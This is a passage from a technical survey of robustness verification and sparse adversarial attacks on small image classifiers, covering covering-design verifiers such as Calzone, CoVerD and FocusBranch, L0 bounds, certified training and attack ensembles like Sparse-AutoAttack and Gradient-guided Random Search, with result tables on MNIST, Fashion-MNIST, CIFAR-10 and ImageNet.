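Boxes are also convenient because most existing verifiers were built for L∞ perturbations, which form a box too. The verifiers in this section use GPUPoly, which runs bound propagation on GPUs. Bound propagation computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 from two pixels a and b. If a is free and b is fixed at 0.2, the neuron's value lies between 0.4 and 2.4. If both are free, it lies between −2 and 3. The verifier proves a box robust if the limits at the last layer guarantee that the right class outscores every other class.

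If GPUPoly cannot verify a set of 34 pixels, the result is inconclusive. GPUPoly replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, so its bounds may be too loose to prove robustness. Or the network may make an error when all 34 pixels change at once, even though changing any four of them is not enough to cause it.

A box that frees more pixels covers more groups of k pixels but is harder to verify. Freeing all 784 pixels would cover every group in one call, but that box contains every possible image, and no useful network gives them all the same label. The verifier therefore has to use many medium-sized sets of pixels, chosen so that every group of k pixels lies within at least one set. A collection of equal-sized sets with this property is called a covering design.

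Deng and colleagues give a small example with four pixels, numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8, where the sets have to cover every pair:

| Set | Pairs inside it |
|---|---|
| {1, 3, 7} | 1–3, 1–7, 3–7 |
| {1, 3, 8} | 1–3, 1–8, 3–8 |
| {3, 7, 8} | 3–7, 3–8, 7–8 |

Three proofs settle all six pairs. Two are not enough, because any two of these 3-pixel sets share a pair and so cover only five.

The saving is far larger on a real image. For k = 4, each set of 34 pixels covers 46,376 groups, so covering all 15.6 billion groups takes at least about 337,000 sets. Real coverings need more because some groups fall in more than one set.

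### Calzone

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen turned this idea into a verifier called Calzone in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (2023). They describe it as the first to give exact answers for L0 attacks, as far as they know. Its main problem is choosing the size of the sets, since the best size depends on the network, the image and the budget. Calzone works in four stages:

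1. For every set size up to 99 pixels, draw 400 random sets and run GPUPoly on their boxes. Record the share of boxes proven and the average time per box.
2. Use these estimates to plan which sizes to use, both for the first covering and for every later one.
3. Cover the image with sets of the chosen size and run GPUPoly on each. If a set fails, cover that set with smaller ones and try again.
4. If a set of only k pixels still fails, pass it to an exact solver.

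The plan in stage 2 comes from dynamic programming, which solves the small cases first and reuses the answers. The time added by splitting a failed set depends on how many smaller sets are needed to cover it, how long each takes to check, and how many will fail and need splitting in turn. These times are already available for all smaller sizes when the calculation compares the options for a given size.

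The exact solver in stage 4 uses mixed-integer programming. A typical neuron in these networks outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear once it is known to be on or off. The solver adds a binary variable for each neuron whose state is not known and searches the combinations. This produces either a proof of robustness for those k pixels or an adversarial image. The method is slow, and a baseline that used only mixed-integer programming could not handle even k = 3.

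Every failed set either shrinks or goes to the exact solver, so Calzone will reach an answer if it has enough time. It typically finished within a few minutes for budgets of up to 5 pixels, and within a few hours on the hardest cases.

### Letting the sets vary in size

Calzone's running time depends on how many sets its coverings contain. Finding the smallest covering is an open problem for most sizes, so Calzone extended coverings from a public repository. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues give two examples where Calzone's coverings had about 4 and 8.4 times as many sets as the Schönheim bound, a known lower bound.

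Their own verifier, CoVerD, gets more economical coverings from finite geometry. The simplest case is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines. Each line contains three points, and every pair of points lies on exactly one line, so no pair is covered twice:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Such geometries exist only for certain numbers of points, not including 784. CoVerD therefore takes a geometry with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus. If an image had five pixels, deleting points 6 and 7 would leave {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}, plus a single point that covers no pair and can be dropped. The six remaining sets still cover all ten pairs, but their sizes differ. An ordinary covering design requires equal sizes, but verification doesn't require them. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues call the result a covering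 verification design.

For k = 4 on MNIST, one of these designs works as follows. Give each pixel a random label p made of five whole numbers from 0 to 22, such that no label is all zeros or a multiple of another. Then choose five coefficients c from the same range, not all zero, and collect the pixels whose labels satisfy

$$c_1p_1+c_2p_2+c_3p_3+c_4p_4+c_5p_5\equiv 0 \pmod{23}$$

Each choice of coefficients defines one pixel set. Multiplying all five coefficients by the same number gives the same set, so there are (23⁵ − 1)/22 = 292,561 distinct sets.

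Every group of four pixels lies in at least one of these sets. Each pixel imposes one equation on the five unknown coefficients, and four such equations always have a solution other than all zeros. That solution defines a set containing all four pixels.

A pixel satisfies the equation for about one choice of coefficients in 23, so the average set has 784/23, or about 34, pixels. A covering with exactly 34 pixels in every set would need at least 337,000 sets, 15% more than this design. This design needs fewer because its sets vary in size. A set of 40 pixels and a set of 28 together contain 111,865 groups of four pixels, while two sets of 34 contain 92,752. However, the larger sets are also more likely to fail.

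### Choosing a design without building it

Replacing 23 with another prime number gives a design with either fewer, larger sets or more, smaller ones. CoVerD has to compare dozens of candidate designs for each image. Building them all would take too much time and memory, so it predicts how many sets of each size a candidate will contain.

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues proved formulas for the mean and variance of the set sizes that depend only on the design's parameters. CoVerD then assumes that the sizes follow a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It rejects candidates likely to contain sets of more than 200 pixels, the largest size it samples, and predicts the total time for each of the others:

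$$T=\sum_s N_s\,\bigl[\,t_s+(1-p_s)\,R_s\,\bigr]$$

Here Nₛ is the predicted number of sets of size s, and tₛ and pₛ are the average time and success rate from sampling. Rₛ is the time needed to refine a failed set, which Calzone computes by dynamic programming.

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues describe a run on one MNIST image with a fully connected network and k = 4. CoVerD considered 50 candidates. The table compares two of them, giving success rates and times for sets of 34 and 41 pixels, which are close to the two candidates' average set sizes.

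| | Prime 23 | Prime 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Average size | 34.1 pixels | 41.3 pixels |
| Time per set | 16.19 ms | 16.96 ms |
| Success rate | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Size after refinement | 28 pixels | 33 pixels |
| Predicted total time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Seven extra pixels barely change the time per set but make failure almost six times as likely. At these rates, about 17,000 sets would fail in the first design and 47,000 in the second. CoVerD selected the first design, although it has more than twice as many sets.

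It then generated the sets one at a time, so the full design never had to be stored in memory. Each of eight GPUs received its own share of the coefficients and, for each set, computed which pixels satisfied the equation and checked the corresponding box.

Planning took about a minute and the analysis took 23.5 minutes, 11% longer than predicted. CoVerD called GPUPoly 659,326 times, 44% of them for the original design and the rest for refinements. Each call settled about 24,000 groups of four pixels on average. The smallest set that CoVerD had to check contained 8 pixels, so it never needed the exact solver.

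### Exact results on small networks

Both verifiers were tested on the same eight networks. The table gives the exact one-pixel results that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report for Calzone on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The neuron counts come from Deng and colleagues. "PGD" marks networks trained on PGD attacks.

| Dataset | Network | Neurons | Correct | Correct and robust at k = 1 |
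|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, PGD | 1,000 | 99 | 97 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 3,604 | 98 | 95 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, PGD | 3,604 | 94 | 93 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, PGD | 4,504 | 99 | 94 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 34,688 | 97 | 94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, PGD | 3,604 | 83 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, PGD | 4,504 | 86 | 83 |
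| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, PGD | 4,852 | 70 | 61 |

Exact verification of a weak network can be less useful than a conservative certificate for a more accurate classifier. Randomized ablation certified 74.6% of a larger sample of CIFAR-10 images at k = 1, which is higher than the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network here.

For larger budgets, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues ran CoVerD on Calzone's test cases, using eight A100 GPUs. On robust images, CoVerD was faster on average by a factor of 1.3 at k = 3, 2.8 at k = 4 and 5.1 at k = 5. Calzone was sometimes faster, mostly on cases that both finished within minutes. Non-robust images took much less time because the search can stop at the first adversarial image.

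The evaluation also covered three networks at budgets of 5 and 6 pixels on ten images each, excluding misclassified ones. CoVerD finished 73% of these cases within the five-hour limit and proved some images robust to changes to any 6 pixels within 42 minutes.

### Why larger budgets are out of reach

In single-equation designs, each additional pixel in the budget multiplies the number of sets by roughly the prime. With a prime of 23, the 292,561 sets at k = 4 become 6.7 million at k = 5 and 155 million at k = 6. At 16 milliseconds per set, eight GPUs would need almost four hours for k = 5 and about three and a half days for k = 6, before any refinement. Larger sets would reduce these numbers, but only if GPUPoly can prove robustness on them. On the fully connected network in the example, it failed on a third of the sets with 41 pixels.

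Deng and colleagues later compared verifiers at k = 5, giving each one 30 minutes per image and using only images for which they knew of no successful 5-pixel attack. CoVerD did much better on convolutional networks, where it proved 99 of 319 cases, than on fully connected ones, where it proved 1 of 421. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version, which computes bounds over the L0 set itself, proved 375 of the 740 cases, and Deng and colleagues' own verifier, FocusBranch, proved 641.

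All these teams stopped at k = 3 on the largest MNIST network and on the CIFAR-10 network. Deng and colleagues explain that the bounds on these two networks are so loose that verification relies heavily on the slow exact solver. Color makes this worse on CIFAR-10, because changing three pixels allows nine input values to vary.

This method falls far short of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 20 pixels. Even if GPUPoly could verify every box with 200 free pixels, the largest size CoVerD allows, a covering would need more than 300 trillion boxes.

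## Tighter bounds and branching in exact verification

Much of CoVerD's computation goes to attacks that exceed the budget, because it lets every pixel in a set change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen avoid this by computing bounds over only the attacks that the L0 budget allows. Deng and colleagues then found a better way to split up the remaining attacks.

### Adding the k largest contributions

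Bound propagation encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. To get actual limits, the verifier needs the largest and smallest values that such a function g can take over the allowed images. For the L0 set this is surprisingly easy. Define a pixel's contribution as the most that changing it can add to g:

$$a_i=\sum_{c}\max\bigl(w_{i,c}(1-x_{i,c}),\;-w_{i,c}\,x_{i,c}\bigr)$$

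Here w holds the weights of g. A gray pixel with value 0.3 and weight 2 contributes 1.4 when it rises to 1. With weight −3, it contributes 0.9 when it falls to 0. In a color image, each channel moves to whichever end of its range contributes more, and the pixel's contribution is the sum over its three channels.

Contributions to a linear function don't interact, so the worst attack changes the k pixels with the largest ones:

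$$\max_{x'\in S_0(x,k)} g(x')=g(x)+\text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest } a_i$$

Suppose four pixels can increase g by at most 5, 2, 1 and 1. An attack that changes k = 2 of them can add at most 7, while the full box, which lets all four change, gives 9. The smallest value of g is found the same way, using the k largest possible decreases.

A gap of this size can determine whether a proof succeeds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen try to prove that the output of a network with three inputs, two of which the attacker may change, is never negative. The box gives a lower limit of −1, which is too low to prove this. Using the two largest contributions raises the limit to 0.05, which completes the proof.

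The idea goes back to *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), which used a version of it in a network's first layer. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the software library auto_LiRPA, which also has an L0 rule of this kind. Both versions assumed one channel per pixel and values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the rule to color images and other ranges.

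### The convex hull of the L0 set

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also worked out exactly what the convex hull of the L0 set, the smallest convex set containing it, looks like:

$$\mathrm{conv}\,S_0(x,k)=\Bigl\{x+\delta:\;0\le x+\delta\le 1,\;\;\sum_i\max_c\frac{|\delta_{i,c}|}{r_{i,c}}\le k\Bigr\}$$

The number r is how far a value can move in the direction of its change. A value of 0.2 can rise by 0.8 but fall by only 0.2, so raising it by 0.4 or lowering it by 0.1 counts as half a change. The hull is therefore the intersection of the box with a shape like an L1 ball stretched by different amounts in different directions.

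The box and the L1-like shape are both convex and contain the L0 set, so their intersection contains the set's convex hull, which proves one half of the result.

The other half of the proof concerns the corners of the intersection. For a grayscale image, suppose a corner had a partly changed pixel. If the total change is below k, that pixel can move slightly either way without leaving the set. If the total is exactly k, a whole number, some other pixel must be partly changed too, and one can move up while the other moves down. In both cases the point is midway between two others in the set, so it isn't a corner. Every corner therefore changes at most k pixels, each of them fully, so it is in the L0 set. The proof for color images adds a step for the channels.

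A linear function takes its largest value over a convex set at a corner. The sum of the k largest contributions is therefore also the exact maximum over the convex hull of the L0 set, so replacing the set with its hull does not loosen the bound at this step.

The bounds for a whole network are still loose, partly because the verifier chooses each neuron's linear approximation by assuming that the attacker changes the k pixels that are worst for that neuron, even though no single attack can be the worst for every neuron at once.

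### Why nearly equal volumes give different bounds

By Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's formulas, with 20 grayscale pixels and k = 2, the L1-like shape has only about 0.002% more volume than the hull, while the box has about 2.3 trillion times the hull's volume. It might therefore seem simpler to drop the box and keep only the L1-like shape.

However, the L1-like shape gives a worse bound than the box in the four-pixel example. Without the box, one pixel can use the whole budget and move k times as far as the image format allows. The maximum is then k times the largest contribution, or 2 × 5 = 10, compared with 9 for the box and 7 for the hull. The extra volume is tiny and lies in thin spikes around the points where one pixel uses the whole budget, but a linear function reaches its maximum at the tip of a spike.

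Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen saw the same effect on real networks. They tried all three bounds on random sets of up to 200 pixels, using 500 sets of each size. The L0 bound never proved a smaller share of the sets than the box did, and its advantage was greatest for small budgets and large sets. For budgets above 4, even the box did better than the L1-like shape.

### What the tighter bound adds to CoVerD

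The L0 bound alone is rarely enough to prove robustness when any pixel in the image may change. At k = 1, it was enough for 94 of the 97 robust images on the fully connected MNIST network, but only 36 of 95 on the small convolutional MNIST network without adversarial training. It was enough for none on the largest MNIST network or on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

It works much better inside CoVerD, which applies it to one pixel set at a time. With it, more of the large sets pass, so CoVerD needs fewer sets, and each check takes about as long as before.

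Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two versions on each network at the largest budget in CoVerD's original tests. On robust images, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures leave out images on which the old version reached the five-hour limit in all three runs, so they probably understate the gain. The small convolutional MNIST network had three such images at k = 5, and the new version finished each in 72 to 148 minutes. The new version was sometimes slower, but only when both versions finished within minutes.

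### How FocusBranch divides the attacks

CoVerD requires all k changed pixels to lie inside one set. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. Its basic unit is a node, which has a focus set S and a level l and covers every attack that changes at most k − l pixels outside S. A covered attack that changes exactly k pixels must therefore change at least l pixels inside S.

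The bound for a node is the sum of the l largest contributions inside S and the k − l largest among all remaining pixels, including those left in S. Let A, B, C and D be the four pixels from the earlier example, with contributions 5, 2, 1 and 1, and let k = 2. For the focus set {C, D} at level 1, the bound is 1 + 5 = 6. At level 2, both changes must fall on C and D, so the bound drops to 1 + 1 = 2. At level 0, the focus set has no effect, and the bound is the usual 5 + 2 = 7.

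When FocusBranch can't prove a node safe, it splits it in one of two ways:

- If S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch replaces it with the smaller sets of a covering design for groups of l pixels. The level stays the same. At level k, this is how CoVerD refines a failed set.
- If S has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch creates a new node for every other pixel in the image, adds that pixel to S and raises the level by one.

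Neither method loses any attacks, because the new nodes together cover exactly the same attacks as the old one.

Proving nodes safe at low levels can save a lot of work. On a 28 × 28 image at k = 5, a level-1 node with a single focus pixel covers every attack that changes that pixel, including attacks on 15.5 billion groups of five pixels. If FocusBranch proves 700 of the 784 level-1 nodes safe, any successful attack must use only the other 84 pixels, which leaves 31 million groups of five instead of 2.4 trillion. At level 2, FocusBranch then needs to check only the 3,486 pairs among those 84 pixels. At every later level, it likewise skips a node if removing one of its focus pixels gives a node that it has already proved safe.

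The best starting level depends on the network and the image. FocusBranch first samples nodes with different focus-set sizes at every level and records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes. From these figures it predicts the total time for each starting level and picks the fastest. Deng and colleagues admit that one formula in this prediction isn't accurate but works in practice. If the predicted time is more than twice the limit, FocusBranch stops immediately and the image counts as unverified.

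As in Calzone, the exact solver is the last resort, used only for nodes that have narrowed to k specific pixels and still fail. Of the successful verifications, 92.6% never used the solver.

### Results up to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, eight from the CoVerD study and five new ones. They allowed 30 minutes per image on four H100 GPUs, or an hour for the largest network. The table compares FocusBranch with CoVerD using the L0 bound. The row for k = 3 includes all 13 networks, and the other rows leave out the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network.

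| Budget k | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with L0 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

FocusBranch's success rate fell from 87% at k = 5 to 57% at k = 6, and the drop varied widely between networks. At k = 6, it verified 55 of 62 candidates on one small MNIST network but only 4 of 47 on the larger Fashion-MNIST network.

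A candidate is an image that the network classifies correctly and for which nobody has found a successful attack within the budget. Deng and colleagues ruled out images using the gradient attack σ-zero and adversarial examples that FocusBranch and earlier verifiers had found. The success rates cover only candidates, so they are not certified accuracies. The fully connected MNIST network from the CoVerD study classified 99 of 100 images correctly. At k = 5, 68 of them were candidates and FocusBranch verified 47, so the network's true robustness on the 100 images is between 47% and 68%. At k = 6 the range widens to between 13% and 59%.

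On CIFAR-10, the test covered only ten images at k = 3. The network classified nine correctly, five of those were candidates, and FocusBranch verified four.

These networks are all small, with between 384 and 34,688 neurons. By the same count, the PreAct ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained for CIFAR-10 has more than 500,000. Randomized ablation can certify classifiers of that size and larger, but only by changing how they classify.

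FocusBranch checks many nodes at once on each GPU, which CoVerD can't do. To remove the effect of this batching, Deng and colleagues repeated the tests at the largest budgets on one GPU with all parallel processing turned off. FocusBranch verified 292 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for CoVerD with the L0 bound. On convolutional networks it verified 140, compared with 155 for CoVerD. FocusBranch's new way of dividing attacks therefore helps on fully connected networks, while its gain on convolutional ones comes mainly from batching.

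Convolutional networks benefit less because many of their neurons depend on only a small window of pixels. If a search node leaves the positions of even one or two changes unrestricted, those changes can hit the most influential pixels in the window, and the bound hardly tightens. On these networks, FocusBranch nearly always started at level k, where it works much like its predecessor.

### Training networks to be provable

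A defender can leave the verifier unchanged and train the network on its own guaranteed bounds, as RUB does for L1 attacks. For each image, this certified training computes a lower bound on how far the right class outscores each other class under any allowed attack. It then adjusts the weights as if those bounds were the network's real scores.

Chiang and colleagues did this for L0 attacks with interval bounds, the simplest kind, which track only a lower and an upper value for each neuron. In the first layer, each neuron can move by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. This bound is looser than adding contributions because it assumes every pixel can move by a full unit. They trained a separate network for each budget and compared the results with Levine and Feizi's original ablation certificate. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

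| Dataset | Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certified training | 98.4% / 96.0% | 97.8% / 90.8% | 95.2% / 86.8% |
| MNIST | Ablation | 96.7% / 90.3% | 96.7% / 79.1% | 96.7% / 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified training | 48.4% / 40.0% | 42.2% / 31.2% | 37.0% / 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation | 78.3% / 68.6% | 78.3% / 61.3% | 78.3% / 45.0% |

On MNIST, certified training was far ahead at ten pixels, and its guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. On CIFAR-10 it fell far behind, largely because the fully connected networks were poor classifiers. The true gap there may be even wider, since the published formula uses the k largest individual weights, so it covers k channel values rather than k whole pixels.

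Switching to convolutional networks lowered certified accuracy on MNIST at k = 4 from 90.8% to 75.9%, even though Chiang and colleagues had enlarged the first layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 to tighten the bounds. With a 3 × 3 filter, four changed pixels can make up almost half of a neuron's inputs.

auto_LiRPA made certified training practical for more complicated networks. It carries linear functions through the network instead of plain intervals, and works out the bounds automatically for almost any architecture. The type of attack matters only in the step that turns those functions into numbers, so a user can replace a rule for dense perturbations with the L0 rule. The library can also bound the training loss directly, without a separate bound for each class, which keeps training to about three to five times the usual time.

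Xu and colleagues' main image results are for dense perturbations, but they also tested a sparse attack on text, in which the attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms. For a Transformer that classifies sentence sentiment, certified training raised verified accuracy from 38.7% to 77.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.5%.

The five new networks in the FocusBranch study all went through L0 training based on auto_LiRPA. One of them started from the fully connected MNIST network above, which allows a direct comparison:

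| Budget k | Before L0 training: verified / candidates | After L0 training: verified / candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 / 91 | 89 / 89 |
| 4 | 81 / 82 | 80 / 80 |
| 5 | 47 / 68 | 61 / 70 |
| 6 | 13 / 59 | 29 / 60 |

The number of candidates barely changed, so the known attacks succeeded about as often as before, but FocusBranch could verify a larger share of the candidates within the time limit. On this network, L0 training therefore mainly made existing robustness easier to prove. Deng and colleagues note that this form of training works only for fully connected networks.

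The FocusBranch paper also reports an error in auto_LiRPA's L0 verification, which marked some images as verified even though successful attacks within the budget were already known. The code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, but some of these networks rescale their inputs to a different range. The underlying method is sound, and FocusBranch computes its own bounds, so its results don't depend on that code.

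## Testing a claim of sparse robustness

Exact verifiers can't yet handle 20 changed pixels on a network of ordinary size, so most claims of robustness at that budget rest on failed attacks. A single failed attack is weak evidence, and neither sPGD nor the random search Sparse-RS is a safe choice on its own. At 20 pixels, the sAT network's accuracy is about 40 points higher under sPGD, its training attack, than under Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that sPGD was the stronger attack on an ImageNet transformer trained against dense perturbations. At 50 pixels, the transformer kept 30.5% accuracy under sPGD and 40.3% under Sparse-RS.

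### The standard ensembles

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs three attacks in a fixed order, each for 10,000 iterations:

1. sPGD with the unprojected gradient, which updates the proposed color of every pixel.
2. sPGD with the projected gradient, which updates only the pixels it has currently selected.
3. Sparse-RS, which swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen ones and gives each new pixel a random extreme color. It keeps the swap only if the loss moves in the attacker's favor.

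Sparse-RS swaps many pixels at a time early on and only one or two near the end. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it. Once any attack succeeds on an image, the later attacks skip it.

Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, testing an image that survives all three attacks takes the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes through the network: 30,000 for each of the two sPGD runs and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu needed 148 minutes on one GPU to test 1,000 images on their more robust network, sTRADES. They also found that Sparse-RS was still breaking new images at 10,000 iterations, but stopped there because of the computation required. Robust accuracy under sAA is therefore an upper bound that more computation would probably lower.

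The standard ensemble for L1 budgets is L1-AutoAttack, which runs four attacks: two versions of L1-APGD with different loss functions, a search for the nearest decision boundary (FAB), and a random search that changes square regions (Square Attack). It skips images that an earlier attack has broken, so the computation it needs depends on the network. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes on 1,000 images per network. The L1-trained network, with 52.0% robust accuracy, needed about 5,200 passes per image, or roughly 10,000 for each image that survived. sAT, with 0.0% robust accuracy, needed 187 per image.

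The L1-AutoAttack ensemble improves on its best member, L1-APGD, though only slightly on a weak network. When Shirian and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L1 budget of 4, L1-APGD succeeded on 96.2% of images and L1-AutoAttack on 98.5%. A newer ensemble by Scionis and colleagues came within 2.5 points of L1-AutoAttack on all 30 networks they tested, and matched or beat it on 20. Because the two ensembles agree this closely, L1 figures are more trustworthy than pixel figures, which can depend far more on the choice of attack.

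### Where the gradient ranks pixels in the wrong order

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also investigated why sPGD does so badly on sAT and sTRADES. Partway through an attack, the gradient predicts how much changing each untouched pixel would help the attacker. The true effect is the change in the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

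The study ranked the pixels by predicted and by true effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, −0.24 on sAT, and −0.17 on sTRADES. The negative correlations are weak, but they mean that the pixels with the largest effect predicted from the gradient tend to have a smaller true effect than average.

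The gradient is also misleading about which changed pixels to drop. On sTRADES, dropping pixels according to the gradient's ranking raised the margin by 0.336 on average, while dropping them at random raised it by only 0.221.

sPGD is vulnerable to this because it moves to each new set of pixels without checking whether the move helped. An idealized example shows how much the check matters. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every move, each set it tries succeeds with a probability of at most about 1 in 70 million. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

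### Gradient-guided Random Search

The same paper also introduced an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to suggest swaps but never to judge them. Each step works as follows:

1. Score every unchanged pixel by its predicted benefit, and every changed pixel by its estimated contribution to the attack so far.
2. Draw pixels to add and pixels to drop at random, favoring high predicted benefits and low contributions respectively.
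3. Set each new pixel to the extreme color that the gradient's sign indicates.
4. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap only if the true margin falls. Otherwise, return to the previous image and avoid the pixels just tried until another swap succeeds.

The strength of the preference in step 2 depends on a temperature T:

$$P(\text{pixel } i)\propto e^{z_i/T}$$

Here z is a pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses T = 1 for dropping pixels, where the gradient is usually more reliable, which raises the factor to 7.4. A wrong ranking therefore slows the search but can't move it to a worse image.

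The table gives robust accuracy at k = 20 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either sAA or GRS breaks it.

| Network | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | sAA or GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

GRS and sAA are about equally strong on sAT. GRS broke 66 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 58 that GRS missed. On sTRADES the counts were 100 and 33, a difference too large to be due to chance. When GRS accepted every candidate, as sPGD does, accuracy on sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, so most of the attack's strength there comes from its acceptance rule.

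GRS's 3.4-point advantage over Sparse-RS on sTRADES is harder to explain, because none of the single-swap measurements suggests that the gradient should help on this network. The paper leaves this as an open question.

In 18 main settings on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks, GRS was stronger than sAA or within one point of it in 17. It was significantly stronger in 8 and significantly weaker in one, where an L2-trained network kept 6.4% accuracy under GRS and 4.7% under sAA. GRS uses 3 units per image, compared with up to 7 for sAA. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three members of sAA when every member ran on every image. In normal use, sAA skips images it has already broken, so the speedup would be smaller on weak networks.

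GRS still doesn't make sAA redundant, because combining the two lowered accuracy in all but one of the main settings. Neither search has reached its limit. An earlier version of GRS, run for 23,000 steps so that it used about as much computation as sAA, reduced accuracy to 32.1% on sAT and 55.3% on sTRADES.

### What a single budget hides

A test at one pixel budget can make two quite different networks look alike. The next table uses a budget sweep from the same paper. The first three rows give accuracy under sAA, and the last gives accuracy under projected sPGD alone. The 20-pixel column uses a larger set of images than the others.

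| Network and attack | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained, sAA | 44.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| L2-trained, sAA | 59.7% | 31.3% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| sAT, sAA | 72.9% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| sAT, projected sPGD | 80.4% | 78.6% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 72.0% |

The L∞-trained network looks slightly better than the L2-trained one at 20 pixels but is 15 points worse at 5 pixels. Adding GRS to sAA removes the difference at 20 pixels, leaving 3.8% and 3.9%.

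In the last row, a sixfold increase in the budget lowered accuracy under sPGD by only eight points. An attacker who can change more pixels has far more options, so a nearly flat curve suggests that the attack is failing. Sparse-RS confirmed this, as accuracy under it fell from 73.0% to 19.5% on the same network over the same range of budgets.

Minimum-norm attacks can produce a whole curve of robust accuracy against budget in one run. They search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, and the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger change. *σ-zero* (2024) does this for L0. The number of changed values has no useful gradient because it jumps whenever a value starts or stops differing from the original. The attack therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation, such as the sum of δ²/(δ² + σ) over all values, where δ is the change to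 each value. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and, when σ is small, close to 1 for a large change. The attack alternates between finding an adversarial image and reducing the number of changed values in it.

Scionis and colleagues combine several such attacks and keep the smallest successful change for each image. Their method divides a fixed number of network passes among the attacks according to how much each improves the overall result. The networks' rankings depended on the perturbation budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as this budget varied.

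A short attack run can be enough to reject a new defense. More computation can only lower the defense's curve, so if the curve is already below an older defense's curve from a full run, the new defense cannot be better under those attacks.

Their L0 results need more caution, because every attack in the L0 ensemble relies on gradients. sTRADES ranked first among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with 72.2% of the area under an ideal curve that uses the best network for each image. That score is probably too high. In the GRS tests at 20 pixels, sTRADES withstood *σ-zero* on 85.8% of images but withstood sAA on 61.3%. The ensemble came within 2% of the best result from its full set of attacks, but that comparison can't detect a weakness that all the attacks share. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are unreliable for defenses that obscure gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks.

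### Pixels counted as channel values

*σ-zero* minimizes the number of changed channel values, so it is a poor substitute for an attack with a pixel budget. Suppose one adversarial image changes all three channels of 6 pixels (18 values) and another changes one channel of 15 pixels (15 values). *σ-zero* would return the second image. Under a budget of 10 pixels, only the first is allowed, so the test would record a failure even though a valid adversarial image exists. The GRS comparison evaluated *σ-zero* under a pixel budget, which may explain part of the attack's weak performance.

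The opposite mistake is treating accuracy at 20 changed channel values as accuracy at 20 changed pixels, which makes a defense look stronger than it is. A tester can catch both mistakes by saving the adversarial images and counting the pixels that differ from the original in at least one channel.

### Why an L1 test isn't a sparse test

An L1 budget allows concentrated changes but doesn't require them. Shirian and colleagues measured how much L1 attacks depend on concentrating their changes by capping the change to each value. They tested L1-APGD, SLIDE and a minimum-norm attack (FMN) on six undefended networks, with an L1 budget of 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success.

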